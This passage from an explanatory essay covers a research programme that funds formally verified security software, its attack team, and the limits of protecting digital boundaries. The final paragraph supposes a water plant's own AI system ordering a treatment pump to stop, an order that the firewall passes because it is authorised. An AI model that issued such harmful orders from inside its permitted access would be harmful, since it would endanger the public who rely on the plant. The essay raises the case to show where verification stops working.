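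Ammann later succeeded Dalrymple as director. The programme's May 2026 plan starts with cybersecurity and extends to physical systems, such as power grids and water plants, as the tools mature. Ammann explains that the programme now aims to make society more resilient because international agreement on checking powerful AI systems in this way had become less likely.

That month, the programme offered £20 million for verified security software. It planned to fund three to six teams to build the software and a separate team to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, the builders have six weeks to write and verify a component, and the attackers have one week to break it.

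The case for starting with software is strong. In the call for proposals, Ammann's programme argues that if an attacker can only send bits through wires, engineers can in principle describe everything the system might do. A common limit for a network message is 1,500 bytes, or 12,000 bits, so there are at most 2^12,000 messages of that length. A proof can cover all of them, although there are far too many to test one by one.

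Here the outside can vary freely, because a firewall can discard any message it doesn't recognise. An outsider's message affects the network only if the firewall lets it through, whereas the water plant can't keep out the river's leaves, and the river acts directly on the chlorine. There is also practical evidence from HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, in which verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

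But this boundary covers only some attacks. The programme's definition of a purely digital attack excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or use physical signals such as power use. The programme estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost comes from attacks outside the boundary. Attackers can also exploit any unverified layer beneath the program, such as the compiler or the processor.

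The organisers acknowledge that the specification may be incomplete and that the list of threats may omit real ones, so they are paying a team to attack the software. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter inviting applications, Ammann writes that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

Software boundaries are thus easier to defend against omitted influences, at least those that arrive as messages, but they protect much less against omitted harms. A verified firewall at the water plant could stop an outsider from forging an order to the chlorine pump. But if the plant's own AI system ordered the orthophosphate pump to stop, the firewall would let the order through because it came from an authorised computer.
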